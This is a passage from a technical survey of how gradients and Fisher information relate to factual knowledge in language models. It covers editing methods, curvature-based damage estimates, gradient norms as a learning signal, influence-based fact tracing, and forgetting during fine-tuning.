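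| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with a source text | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The model could still read an answer in a passage but had become worse at recalling one. Accuracy fell most on rare kinds of fact. It fell by 78% of its original value for companies' chief executives but changed by only a few points for countries' largest cities. The ranking by frequency is approximate, because Merullo and colleagues took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

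An important direction in the weights can have low curvature because curvature is averaged over prompts. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single prompt in 10,000 and zero for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every prompt. Their averages are 0.01 and 1, so the first direction looks a hundred times less important, even though its curvature is a hundred times higher on the one prompt that uses it. Averaging dilutes the curvature of such rarely used directions. Merullo and colleagues describe them as largely cancelling, but Fisher curvatures are never negative, so they cannot cancel each other.

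Low Fisher information therefore means that changing a parameter does little damage on average over the calibration text. The change can still do damage in particular cases, and this is likely to matter for rare facts.

This doesn't show that CrispEdit destroys rare facts. Merullo and colleagues deleted everything the matrices held in the flatter directions, whereas an editor adds a limited change to the existing weights. The two studies also changed different matrices in different models. Arithmetic provides a partial check, since it depended on flat directions even more than recall did, and arithmetic performance did not drop after 3,000 CrispEdit edits. To check facts the same way, researchers would ask an edited model about hundreds of obscure subjects that appear in neither the edits nor the calibration text.

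### Predicted and measured drift

FisherEdit and CrispEdit use Fisher information to decide which changes to discourage, and neither depends on predicting the amount of damage correctly. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the predicted amount directly in *In-Cell Learning*. They used models that store each weight in four bits, so a range of values rounds to the same stored code. Each weight j can move a distance rⱼ before its code changes. They moved all 1.4 billion such weights in Qwen3-1.7B at random, each by up to a fraction ρ of its rⱼ, and measured how much the loss rose.

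If the moves are uniform between −ρrⱼ and ρrⱼ, their mean square is ρ²rⱼ²/3, and the diagonal Fisher predicts an average rise of

(ρ²/6) Σⱼ Fⱼⱼrⱼ².

Liu and colleagues report a value of 0.00203 for the sum, which gives these predictions:

| ρ | Predicted rise in loss | Measured rise | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.000005 | 0.00008 | 16 |
| 0.25 | 0.00002 | 0.004 | 196 |
| 0.5 | 0.00008 | 0.025 | 291 |
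| 0.75 | 0.00019 | 0.065 | 340 |
| 1 | 0.00034 | 0.130 | 383 |

The smallest change gives a ratio of 15.9, but this measurement is too noisy to show that the prediction works better for small changes. Two runs with different random moves differed by 0.0008, ten times the average rise in loss. At full size, the loss rose 383 times as much as predicted, raising perplexity from 11.3 to 12.9. In a model with four billion parameters, the loss rose 278 times as much as predicted.

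Missing interactions between weights can't explain the error, because the random changes to the weights are independent and average to zero, so the off-diagonal terms of the Fisher matrix cancel on average. Liu and colleagues offer two other explanations, which they can't distinguish with their data. The changes may be too large for a second-order formula, or the scores may be too small. They computed the scores by squaring the gradient of a loss averaged over 1,024 tokens, which makes each score about 1,024 times too low if the tokens' gradients are independent with a mean of zero.

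The table suggests that most of the error comes from the scores. A second-order formula should become accurate as changes shrink, but the prediction was 196 times too low when the change was a quarter of full size, and that ratio only doubled as the change grew. Multiplying the predictions by 1,024 would make them about three to five times too high, which is still a poor forecast but a far smaller error.

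A constant factor of this kind does not harm FisherEdit's ranking of weights, because λ can absorb it. It would matter for certifying that an update stays below a fixed amount of damage. Real edits are also a harder test than random moves, because the missing interactions no longer cancel.

Liu and colleagues also found that a limit with little connection to Fisher information can reduce damage. They trained adapters on new facts, then moved any weight that had left its rounding range back inside. The width of that range was only weakly related to the weight's Fisher score (a rank correlation of −0.175). Yet in Qwen3-1.7B, this step cut perplexity on unrelated passages from 44.1 to 35.5, though it also lowered recall of the new facts from 95.5% to 90.9%. Like the AlphaEdit results, this suggests that limiting the size of an update provides much of the protection. A Fisher-based method should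 therefore have to outperform a well-tuned size limit.

### Changes to internal states

The second-order formula is much more accurate when the change is small and nobody has to simplify the Fisher matrix. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, applied it to changes in a hidden state h instead of the weights. If J describes how h affects the final hidden state and H is the Fisher matrix of the output distribution with respect to that final state, then a small change δ produces

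KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, where G = JᵀHJ.

G is manageable because a hidden state has only a few thousand entries, while even one weight matrix has millions. Picozzi compared the prediction with the measured divergence in 99 cases, using 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and changes at three depths. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. So the large errors in weight space come from estimating scores badly, dropping interactions or making changes too large for the formula, rather than from a flaw in the theory.

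The same matrix shows how to change an answer with little disturbance. If q is the gradient of the desired outcome with respect to h, the step is proportional to

(G + αR)⁻¹q,

where αR is a small term that keeps the inverse stable. Like FisherEdit, this puts most of the change where it costs least, but it also accounts for interactions. Picozzi reports that averaging G over a set of reference prompts yields updates that also work on new prompts, and that the correction improves knowledge editing as well as steering. Across these uses, it reduced unwanted changes by up to a factor of about 100 compared with steps that ignore G. An average over reference prompts has the same blind spot as an average over MMLU questions, however, because a fact that none of the prompts calls on contributes nothing to G.

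## Does the size of a gradient measure how much a model has to learn?

Anyone planning an update needs to know how much training the new fact will take, as well as what the training might damage. The size of the gradient looks like a natural estimate. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient for the target answer, and to a first approximation the loss falls by

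η‖g‖².

Surprising text also tends to produce large gradients. *Gradient Localization Improves Lifelong Pretraining of Language Models* (2024) measured gradient norms in two sizes of GPT-2 and found that in every layer they were 4 to 15 times as large for factual phrases as for random pretraining text. Length may account for part of the gap. Each loss is an average over tokens, and different tokens' gradients partly cancel, so a long sample tends to have a smaller gradient than a short phrase.

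*Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) considered using the gradient's squared norm to choose which task to train a network on next, and showed that it favours tasks whose loss varies a lot. The average squared norm includes the gradient's variance, which can be large even when there is nothing to learn. Suppose a text records the tosses of a fair coin and the model gives heads a probability of 0.5. In the one-logit model, the gradient has size 0.5 at every toss, but further training cannot help the model predict the next one.

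A single fact has a fixed answer, so this kind of noise matters less. The bigger problem is that a gradient is a slope, so it doesn't show how far the weights have to move.

### Slope and distance

Suppose training has to raise the probability of the right answer to 0.99. In the one-logit model, the logit that corresponds to a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), so the logit has to rise by

s = 4.6 − log(p/(1 − p)).

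| Probability before training, p | Size of gradient, 1 − p | Gradient divided by true Fisher, 1/p | Loss, −log p | Logit shift needed, s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.00 | 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 18.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.7 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 |

An answer with a probability of one in a million needs twice the shift of an answer with a probability of one in a hundred, but their gradients differ by only 1%. The gradient can therefore separate facts the model has learned from facts it hasn't, but it is a poor guide to how large a shift each unlearned fact needs.

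Dividing by the true Fisher overcorrects, because the Fisher's value at the starting point is far too low for so large a change. The result is shifts of 100 and a million when 9.2 and 18.4 are enough. The plain loss is a much better guide, because the shift required for an unlikely answer is almost exactly the loss plus 4.6. The loss also takes only a forward pass to compute.

The weight change needed to shift the logit depends on how sensitive the logit is to the weights. Let c be the vector of rates at which the logit changes with each weight. The gradient has length (1 − p)‖c‖, and if the rates stay constant, the smallest weight change that shifts the logit by s has length s/‖c‖. Suppose two facts both start at p = 0.01, with ‖c‖ = 1 for one and 10 for the other. Their gradients have lengths 0.99 and 9.9, and the weight changes needed to reach p = 0.99 have lengths 9.2 and 0.92. Among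 equally improbable facts, then, a larger gradient means that a smaller weight change is needed.

The number of training steps is different again. When gradient descent takes very small steps, the number it needs to move the logit from z₀ to z₁ is proportional to

(z₁ − z₀) + (exp z₁ − exp z₀),

if c stays the same. To reach a probability of 0.5, this comes to 5.6 for a fact that starts at 0.01 and 14.8 for one that starts at one in a million. To reach 0.99, it comes to 108 and 117, because the gradient shrinks as the answer becomes likely and most of the steps go into the last stretch. A fact that starts at 0.90 still needs 92, although its gradient is only a tenth as large at the start. The cost of learning a fact therefore depends a great deal on where training stops. *On the Statistical Benefits of Curriculum Learning* (2021) makes a related point about choosing tasks: always taking the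 largest immediate gain need not give the largest total gain in the long run.

### What else changes the norm

Length affects the size of the gradient even when the content is equally unfamiliar. *In Good GRACEs* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that the norm of a gradient averaged over a response of T tokens falls roughly as 1/log T, so the norm for a 1,000-token response would be about a third of that for a 10-token response. The paper suggests that longer responses contain a larger share of unimportant tokens. Averaging could also shrink the gradient for a long name, since its later tokens are often easy to predict from the first.

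The content of the extra text also matters. Li, Li and Zhou (2024), in *What Happened in LLM Layers when Trained for Fast vs. Slow Thinking*, measured gradients in the attention layers of ten models. Answers to mathematics and commonsense questions gave much larger gradients without reasoning steps than with detailed ones. Lengthening passages of encyclopedia text did not reduce gradients in the same way. Passages on unpopular topics gave larger gradients than passages on popular ones. They also shuffled the answers to some mathematics questions so that every question had a wrong answer. Without reasoning steps, the gradients for right and wrong answers were similar. So the gradient norm can show that an answer is unexpected, but not whether it is true.

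Information in the prompt can make the gradient small even when the weights lack the fact. If a passage states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, a model can copy "Paris" from it, and the gradient for "Paris" will be close to zero. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, saw something similar when they trained small models on four synthetic tasks with varying numbers of worked examples in the prompt. In two tasks, operations on bits and on strings, more examples lowered the average gradient norm during training, and the models came to depend on the examples and did badly when the examples followed a wrong rule. In the other two, arithmetic modulo 10 and a letter-shifting cipher, the norm did not fall and the models mostly did not become more dependent.

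Uzunoglu and colleagues take the smaller gradient norm as a sign that copying from the context is a simpler solution than learning the rule. If so, a small gradient can accompany learning that stores less in the weights. When they fine-tuned larger models with relevant documents in the prompt, the gradient in the feed-forward layers also shrank relative to the gradient in attention, significantly in 19 of 20 comparisons. A gradient used to measure missing knowledge should therefore be computed on a prompt that doesn't contain the answer.

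Normalisation, which transformers use to rescale hidden states, also changes the gradient's norm. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) derives the gradient for a model with one matrix before the normalisation and another after it. Normalisation divides the error that reaches the first matrix by the length of the hidden state, so doubling that length halves the gradient. Turning the longer vector through the same angle takes twice the weight change, so, as with c, the gradient shrinks as the required change grows.

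Even when another model supplies a direct measure of disagreement, the norm mixes it with confidence. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, studied training in which a student model writes text and a stronger teacher model scores each token. Their loss is half the squared gap between the two models' log-probabilities for that token. If q is the student's probability for the token, the absolute entries of the gradient at the student's logits add up to

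2 × |gap| × (1 − q).

If the teacher gives a token half the probability that the student does, the gap is 0.69. The total is then 0.14 if q is 0.9 and 1.25 if q is 0.1, nine times as large for the same gap. In the reported runs, the tokens to which the student gave low probability also tended to have the largest gaps, so both factors concentrated the gradient on the same tokens. Giving those tokens still more weight improved several mathematics scores but lowered others, so the results don't clearly show that the tokens with the largest gradients are the most useful to learn from.

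### Choosing data and teachers

The norm may still help to choose training data, even if it is a poor measure of what a model lacks. *TuneAhead* (2026) uses the mean and variance of the gradient norm over a short trial run, along with other measurements, to predict how well full fine-tuning will go. It treats very small norms as a sign that the data adds little and very large ones as a risk of instability. The prediction is for a whole training run, so it reveals little about any one fact.

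Panigrahi and colleagues tested the norm more directly, as a way to pick a teacher. A student model learns from solutions that a teacher model has written, and the most capable teacher is often not the best one for a given student. The researchers compared 15 teachers at several sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make the text more random). Before any training, they computed the student's gradients on solutions to 512 problems from each combination of teacher and temperature. They multiplied each response's gradient by the logarithm of the response's length, to offset the effect of length, and compressed the result into a vector h of 512 numbers. G-Norm is the average of ‖h‖². G-Vendi measures how varied the directions of these vectors are, regardless of their size.

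Their own score, GRACE (Gradient Cross-validation Evaluation), combines size and direction. It is the average of

hᵀΣ⁻¹h,

where Σ is the average of uuᵀ over gradients u from other problems, each scaled to length one, plus a small constant for stability. Apart from the rescaling, Σ is an empirical Fisher matrix in the compressed space. A gradient raises the score most if it points where few other gradients do. Low scores on both GRACE and G-Norm should indicate a good teacher.

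The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter LLaMA student on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. "Accuracy lost" is the difference, in percentage points, between the student's accuracy with the best teacher and its accuracy with the teacher selected using the score. The paper gives two values for G-Norm on GSM8K.

| Score | GSM8K, rank correlation with student's accuracy | GSM8K, accuracy lost | ARC, rank correlation | ARC, accuracy lost |
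|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.86 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 1.5 |
| G-Norm | 0.55 | 4.9 or 10.8 | 0.43 | 2.4 |
| G-Vendi | 0.44 | 14.5 | 0.11 | 19.1 |
| Student's loss before training | 0.44 | 5.4 | 0.14 | 12.9 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 0.11 | 7.7 | 0.82 | 2.4 |

G-Norm did better than the student's loss on both correlations, and it matched GRACE on a harder mathematics dataset, where both had correlations of about 0.9. The size of the gradient therefore helps predict how useful a text will be. But the better texts had smaller gradients, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a large gradient meant that a text had more to teach the model.

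Panigrahi and colleagues found that G-Norm was highest when the student served as its own teacher, even though a student needs no updating to imitate itself. This casts doubt on their interpretation that a low G-Norm means the student needs less updating to reduce its loss. When the targets are the student's own answers, G-Norm roughly measures the true Fisher information, which can be large even though the gradients average to zero. The norm is high because the student is uncertain, as it was for the coin tosses.

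G-Norm was also only weakly related to how well the student fitted the teacher's solutions after training. Its correlation was 0.34 with the student's loss on held-out problems and zero with the gap between training and held-out loss. When Panigrahi and colleagues varied only the teacher's temperature, G-Norm tended to rank the options in reverse, with a correlation of −0.53. They also point out that a repetitive teacher could get a misleadingly low GRACE score, because repetition makes text predictable but not instructive.

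A later comparison was less favourable to GRACE. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained five students on long solutions from 11 teachers. The average correlation with the students' final accuracy was 0.59 for GRACE, 0.55 for G-Norm, 0.53 for solution length and 0.49 for the student's loss. A score that also uses how highly the student ranks each token reached 0.86. G-Norm still had some practical value. Students trained on the solution with the smallest gradient among 33 candidates for each problem scored 2.5 to 5.2 points higher than with random choice. Choosing by lowest loss did worse than choosing by gradient for four of the five students.

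These tests hold the problem fixed and vary how a teacher explains it, so a small gradient suggests that the explanation suits the student. It doesn't show that the student knows more about that problem than about another one with a larger gradient.

### Surprise as a signal for memory

Some models use gradients to decide what to remember while they read. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, add a memory to a language model in the form of a small network M, whose weights keep changing as text comes in. They define the surprise of an input x as the gradient of the memory's loss on it, and use that gradient as the update:

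Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ),

where θₜ is a step size that depends on the input. An input the memory predicts badly changes it a lot, and a familiar one hardly changes it.

Gradient size is a more plausible measure of distance here than in ordinary language modelling, because the loss is a squared error. The memory learns to return a vector v when it receives a key k, and its loss is ‖M(k) − v‖². If M is a single matrix, the gradient has length 2‖e‖‖k‖, where e is the error Mk − v, and the smallest change that would correct the error has length ‖e‖/‖k‖. For keys of equal length, the gradient's length is therefore proportional to the size of the required change. It keeps growing with the error, whereas the gradient of −log p with respect to the logits levels off.

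Even so, surprise at a single moment is an unreliable guide to what is worth storing. Behrouz and colleagues note that the gradient can become very small after a few surprising inputs, so the memory misses what comes next. An unexpected announcement may be followed by details that are individually unsurprising but still important. They therefore carry some of the earlier surprise forward:

Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ) and Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

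If ηₜ stays at 0.9, about 35% of a surprise remains after ten tokens. The model can set ηₜ near zero when the subject changes. *ATLAS* (2025), which builds on this work, measures surprise over a window of text instead of one token at a time.

Titans outperformed transformers with the same context window, but that comparison tested the whole design and didn't isolate the surprise signal. *On Memory* (2025) tested Titans-style memories in models that predict the next frame of a video. The models with these memories did worse than the baseline on most measures of image quality, although they had lower error in their internal representation. One proposed reason is that predicting the next frame depends mainly on recent frames, while the memory keeps surprising ones. Another is that training had to ignore part of the gradient, so surprise alone may not explain the worse image quality.

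For factual knowledge, this kind of surprise measures what the memory lacks, which may differ from what the rest of the model lacks. Even if the main network already stores the location of the Eiffel Tower, a sentence stating that location could produce a large gradient in the memory, which has not yet processed the sentence.

### Comparing the gradient with the actual cost of learning

Researchers could test this directly by recording the gradient for each of several hundred facts before training, then teaching the model those facts and measuring how much learning each one took. They could count the times the model sees a fact before it answers correctly, or measure how far its weights move when it learns that fact alone. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) applied the first measure to a whole dataset, counting how often a model had to see each example before it had memorised a given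 share of the text. Larger models generally needed fewer repetitions, so the same sentence can take different amounts of training in different models. The test would also have to account for the loss and the length of the answer, because the gradient might predict the amount of learning only because it is related to them.

No one appears to have published this test on individual facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) came closest in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, but they did not use gradients. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identification codes of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, and checked after each of 20 epochs which codes it had learned. Before training, they had sampled 50 answers for each term. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs to learn a code if at least one of those answers was right, and 11.4 if none was. The difference remained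 after they accounted for how often the terms and codes appear in the medical literature.

Their results suggest that the gradient would be a poor guide to how long the hardest facts take to learn. The model took an average of 3.4 epochs to learn the codes that it had got right in some samples but fewer than 10%. If we treat each code as a single answer with about that probability, the error at its logit is between 0.9 and 1. For the codes the model never got right, the error is also close to 1. The error therefore differs by at most about 10% between the two groups, while their training times differ more than threefold. Differences in ‖c‖ could make the full gradients more or less informative than the error alone, so the full gradients would have to be measured.

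Results for the plain loss are mixed. *How Well Can Knowledge Edit Methods Edit Perplexing Knowledge?* (Ge, Rudzicz and Zhu, 2024) compared the loss on a new answer before an edit with the loss remaining afterwards, using 2,000 CounterFact edits for each model. Across three models and four editing methods, the correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.64, so the initial loss explained between 0.4% and 41% of the variation. The correlation was weakest for ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J, the largest model. However, the remaining loss measures how incomplete an edit was, and even a completely successful edit could have required a large change to the weights.

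The gradient might add something to the loss if researchers used it differently. In the one-logit model, ‖c‖ equals ‖g‖/(1 − p), so the predicted weight change is

s(1 − p)/‖g‖.

The ratio divides the logit shift s, which comes from the model's initial probability for the answer, by the norm. A first test would be whether this ratio predicts the measured weight change better than the loss alone. The ratio assumes that the logit responds to the weights at a constant rate. That becomes less plausible as the required change grows, so the ratio may well fail for the facts furthest from what the model already knows.

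## Does the direction of a gradient show which knowledge is missing?

A gradient's direction has an entry for every weight, so it could carry far more information about a fact than the gradient's size, which is a single number. The direction shows which inputs an update would make a layer respond to and which output the layer would then move towards. But that output comes mostly from the target answer, which somebody has to supply.

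### What an update writes

In the MLP formula Σᵢ f(x·aᵢ)bᵢ, the gradient for each key aᵢ is a multiple of the input x, and the gradient for each value bᵢ is a multiple of the error signal δ. For a single token, a training step of size η therefore gives

aᵢ′ = aᵢ − ηεᵢx and bᵢ′ = bᵢ − ηkᵢδ,

where εᵢ is the error at the unit's input and kᵢ is its activation. The first change adds or subtracts a copy of x, so the unit responds more or less strongly the next time a similar input arrives. The second moves the layer's output against the error. Katz and colleagues call this mechanism "imprint and shift".

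The content of the shift is clearest at the top of the network. Each token k has an output embedding eₖ, a vector whose inner product with the final hidden state gives the token's logit. If t is the target and we ignore normalisation, the direction in which the final hidden state should move is

eₜ − Σₖ pₖeₖ,

the target's embedding minus the average embedding of the model's current predictions. For a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, this is roughly "Paris" minus "Rome". Because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, the same vector also reaches the lower layers, where it mixes with errors that come back through the layers above.

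Katz and colleagues read these error signals by scoring them against every token in the vocabulary, a technique others had used on hidden states. They applied it to 100 CounterFact edits in GPT-2 and Llama2-7B. When they edited GPT-2 small to complete "Obama grew up in" with "Paris", the word "Paris" appeared in most layers, along with related words such as "Macron". Some vectors in the lower layers were harder to interpret. In GPT-2 XL, the error signals were largest at the subject's tokens in the first layers and at the prompt's last token in about the second quarter of the layers.

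They also tried editing without a backward pass. They took the key k at the prompt's last token and added ηeₜkᵀ to the second MLP matrix of one layer, where eₜ is the target's embedding and η is a scaling factor. Over 1,000 edits, this installed the new answer about as reliably as the leading methods, but ROME did better on paraphrases and on leaving other answers unchanged. The success of such a crude edit suggests that much of a gradient step's effect comes from writing the target's embedding into the layer, regardless of where the model stores the old fact.

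### When nobody supplies the answer

Finding "Paris" in a gradient is no sign that the model lacked it, because "Paris" was the target. Even the rest of the direction doesn't show whether the model already knew the answer. The vector above equals

(1 − pₜ)(eₜ − Σₖ qₖeₖ),

where the sum runs over the wrong answers and qₖ = pₖ/(1 − pₜ) is each one's share of the remaining probability. If those shares stay the same, the model's confidence in the target affects only the factor in front. In the one-logit model, a fact with probability 0.01 and the same fact with probability 0.99 have gradients that point in exactly the same direction.

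If nobody knows the right answer, gradients for answers drawn from the model give no direction, because they average to zero. The gradient for a guess points towards that guess, whether it is "Rome" or "Paris". A step that makes the model's current answer less likely raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. If the model gives "Rome" 0.90, "Milan" 0.06 and "Paris" 0.01, the step moves it towards its second most likely answer, raising the logit for "Milan" six times as much as the logit for "Paris".

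### From a document to an answer

The missing fact often comes in a document. Training on the document's text with next-word prediction trains the model to continue that text word for word, which is different from answering a question about it. Su, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrievable Gradients* that Llama models answered questions worse after one raw gradient step on relevant passages than with no update.

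Their method, ReGrad, trains the model so that these steps become useful. It computes gradients only for a LoRA adapter with weights θ. For a set of passages C, the update is

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ Σ g_C,

where g_C is the next-word gradient for one passage and α contains a step size for each matrix of the adapter. During a preparatory phase, ReGrad applies this update, asks a question without showing the passages, and adjusts θ and α to lower the loss on the correct answer. It therefore learns starting weights from which an ordinary document gradient also improves question answering. Afterwards, it stores a gradient for every passage. For each new question, it finds three passages by matching words, applies their gradients, generates an answer and discards the update.

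The table shows average scores over nine sets of general, legal and medical questions.

| | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.4 | 44.2 | 50.3 |
| Fine-tuned, with no passages or gradients | 51.4 | 53.5 | 58.8 |
| Fine-tuned, with passages in the prompt | 53.5 | 57.3 | 61.3 |
| ReGrad | 59.2 | 61.9 | 64.4 |
| ReGrad, with passages in the prompt | 63.4 | 66.0 | 67.3 |

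With the largest model, ReGrad scored 14.1 points higher than the original model, but fine-tuning without document gradients gained 8.5 points. The remaining 5.6 points are a better estimate of the gradients' contribution, which was about 8 points in the smaller models. When Su and colleagues replaced the relevant gradients with random ones from the store, the model did only slightly better than the original. This supports the idea that the gradients carry information about particular documents, although the random gradients might also have lowered the score by adding irrelevant facts.

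The preparation doesn't transfer well between subjects. With starting weights learned on general questions, ReGrad lowered the three-billion-parameter model's medical score from 59.7 to 45.5. Further preparation on medical questions raised it to 61.7. ReGrad also doesn't detect missing knowledge. It picks passages by their words and applies the update whether or not the model already knows the answer.

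### Tracing a fact to training text

Researchers can compare two gradients instead of interpreting one. Layer Gradient Analysis compares the gradients for two answers to the same prompt. Fact tracing compares the gradient for a question and its answer with the gradients for training texts, to find the texts the model learned the answer from.

The simplest score is again an inner product, g_q · g_m, where q is the question and m a training text. It estimates the effect of a single training step. Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, estimate how the fully trained model would change if the text had more weight in the training data. At a minimum of the training loss, giving the text a small extra weight moves the weights of the network by an amount proportional to −H⁻¹g_m, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The resulting score is

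influence = g_qᵀH⁻¹g_m.

The inverse gives less weight to directions in which the loss is steeply curved, because a change there would raise the loss on the rest of the training data. Suppose that almost all text uses one direction, with a curvature of 100, and few texts use a second, with a curvature of 1. The question's gradient is (10, 2), an unrelated text's is (10, 0), and that of a text that states the fact is (2, 3). The plain inner products with the question's gradient are 100 for the unrelated text and 26 for the text that states the fact, so the unrelated text ranks first. Dividing each direction's term by its curvature changes the scores to 1 and 6.2, so the text that states the fact ranks first.

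Training of large models usually stops away from a minimum. At such points the Hessian can have negative or zero curvature in some directions, which makes its inverse meaningless. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix plus a small constant on the diagonal. For models that predict the next word, the Gauss–Newton matrix is the true Fisher. They approximated it with EK-FAC, a version of K-FAC that keeps its directions but measures the curvature along each one separately. They applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters.

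They found that a training text had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the order was reversed, the influence fell almost to zero. This fits with models storing the two directions of a fact separately. A text can therefore state a fact without its gradient resembling that of a question about the fact.

### Stating a fact and influencing the answer

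*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference with an eight-billion-parameter model and about 5,400 facts. Its method, TrackStar, first divides each weight's gradient by the square root of the optimiser's running average of squared gradients, which works as a diagonal Fisher correction. It then compresses the gradients, shrinks their components along directions that many of them share, and scales each gradient to length one. The shared directions include those common to the test questions, such as the direction for their template.

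The table shows results for a search through 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences. The last column gives the average rise in the answer's probability, in percentage points, after one training step on a retrieved sentence. BM25 is a standard search method that matches words and uses no gradients.

| Sentences ranked by | Facts with a supporting sentence in the top ten | Rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
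| Inner product of gradients | 11.4% | 0.35 |
| The same, with each gradient scaled to length one | 35.8% | 0.65 |
| The same, with the optimiser's correction | 41.3% | 0.71 |
| TrackStar | 49.6% | 0.90 |
| BM25 | 77.3% | 0.41 |
| Known supporting sentences | – | 0.52 |

Removing the gradients' lengths helped most, so direction was the more informative part. Word matching was much better than TrackStar at finding sentences that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's choices raised the answer's probability more. The same happened when Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages of the model's training data. BM25, a word-matching method, found a supporting passage for 84.5% of facts and TrackStar for 51.5%, but a training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability by 2.11 points, compared with 0.83 for BM25's. Measuring the rise in probability favours gradient methods,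 because an inner product of gradients approximates the effect of a single small step.

Many of the passages TrackStar retrieved supported the answer without containing the fact. For the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage described a professor in California with the same first name. The model may have guessed "Addis Ababa" from the name alone. A passage with a similar gradient can therefore show the basis for a guess, which helps explain an error but doesn't prove that the model has learned the fact.

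Gradients are also hard to use for facts the model knows well, because they have almost vanished. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents had taught the model each fact. EK-FAC found 70% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but only 45% when each had 50. Other gradient methods mostly did worse, and adding irrelevant documents that copied the questions' format lowered the scores further.

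Yu and colleagues trace much of the problem to the factor 1 − p. The usual gradient equals that factor times the gradient of the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), with its sign reversed. When p is close to 1, the word that states the fact can therefore contribute almost nothing to a document's total. In one test with irrelevant documents, a plain inner product of gradients found 1% of the right documents. Switching to log-odds raised this to 35%, scoring each document by its ten best words raised it to 30%, and doing both raised it to 100%. In the one-logit model, the log-odds gradient is the vector c, however sure the model is. It is better for tracing knowledge that the model has, but by design it does not show whether the knowledge is missing.

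### Similar format, similar gradient

Two gradients can also be similar for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, including true or false, four lettered options, and structured text. The cosine between gradients, corrected for noise within each dataset, was about 0.4 for different benchmarks with the same answer format and about zero for the same questions in a different kind of format. The pattern held in eight models from four families and was present from the earliest stages of training.

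One possible reason is that the error signal begins with the embedding of the target, and "True" is the same target whatever the question is about. Kim and colleagues left the embedding matrices out of their gradients so that shared answer words couldn't create similarity, but the answer's embedding still enters the error that reaches every other layer. Their study compared whole tasks, so the gradients for two facts in the same format may still differ in informative ways. Comparisons of gradients for facts should at least put all the questions in one format and include unrelated facts with the same answer.

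A more general doubt comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), who found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They blame approximation errors and incomplete training, but also the definition of influence functions, because a change in the weights need not correspond to a change in behaviour.

### How new facts disturb old ones

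A training step on a new fact also shifts the layer's output for old facts with overlapping keys. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* considers many new facts at once. Let δ_b be the error for new fact b. If all keys share a common component, so that any two overlap by about α, the average change in the output for an old fact is

−ηα × (average of δ_b over the new facts).

This expression is the same for every old fact, so they all shift in the same direction. The shift reflects what the new facts have in common, because the parts of their errors that differ largely cancel.

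To test this, the paper took a transformer that had learned two sets of invented biographies, A and B, with answers from separate lists, and trained it on new people whose answers came from B's list. Its recall of A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then slowly declined. During the collapse, the common shift favoured all the answers on B's list over those on A's. Subtracting the average change in the logits of A's facts removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

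The recovery depends on normalisation, which fixes the length of the hidden state, so a large common shift leaves less of that length for the part that distinguishes one fact from another. At first this does no harm to the new facts, because the model hasn't learned them yet. Once it has, the shift interferes with them, and training reverses it.

Something similar happened in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained model. When it learned random facts about invented people, its recall of CounterFact facts collapsed and then recovered. When it learned who manufactures various real products, its recall of the old facts did not recover. The paper's explanation is that the kind of product hints at the kind of manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, removing the largest rank-one piece of each matrix's update restored most of the lost facts, while removing a random piece of the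 same size had no effect. The removal also erased some of the new facts, but once the model had learned some of them, the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on new facts.

The strongest direction in an update can therefore reflect the type of answer that the new facts share, with the individual facts in weaker directions. A wrong answer after an update is also poor evidence that the model has lost the old knowledge. These conclusions rest on one pretrained model, and the two kinds of new facts differed in other ways besides how predictable their answers were.

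### Learning a direction from many gradients

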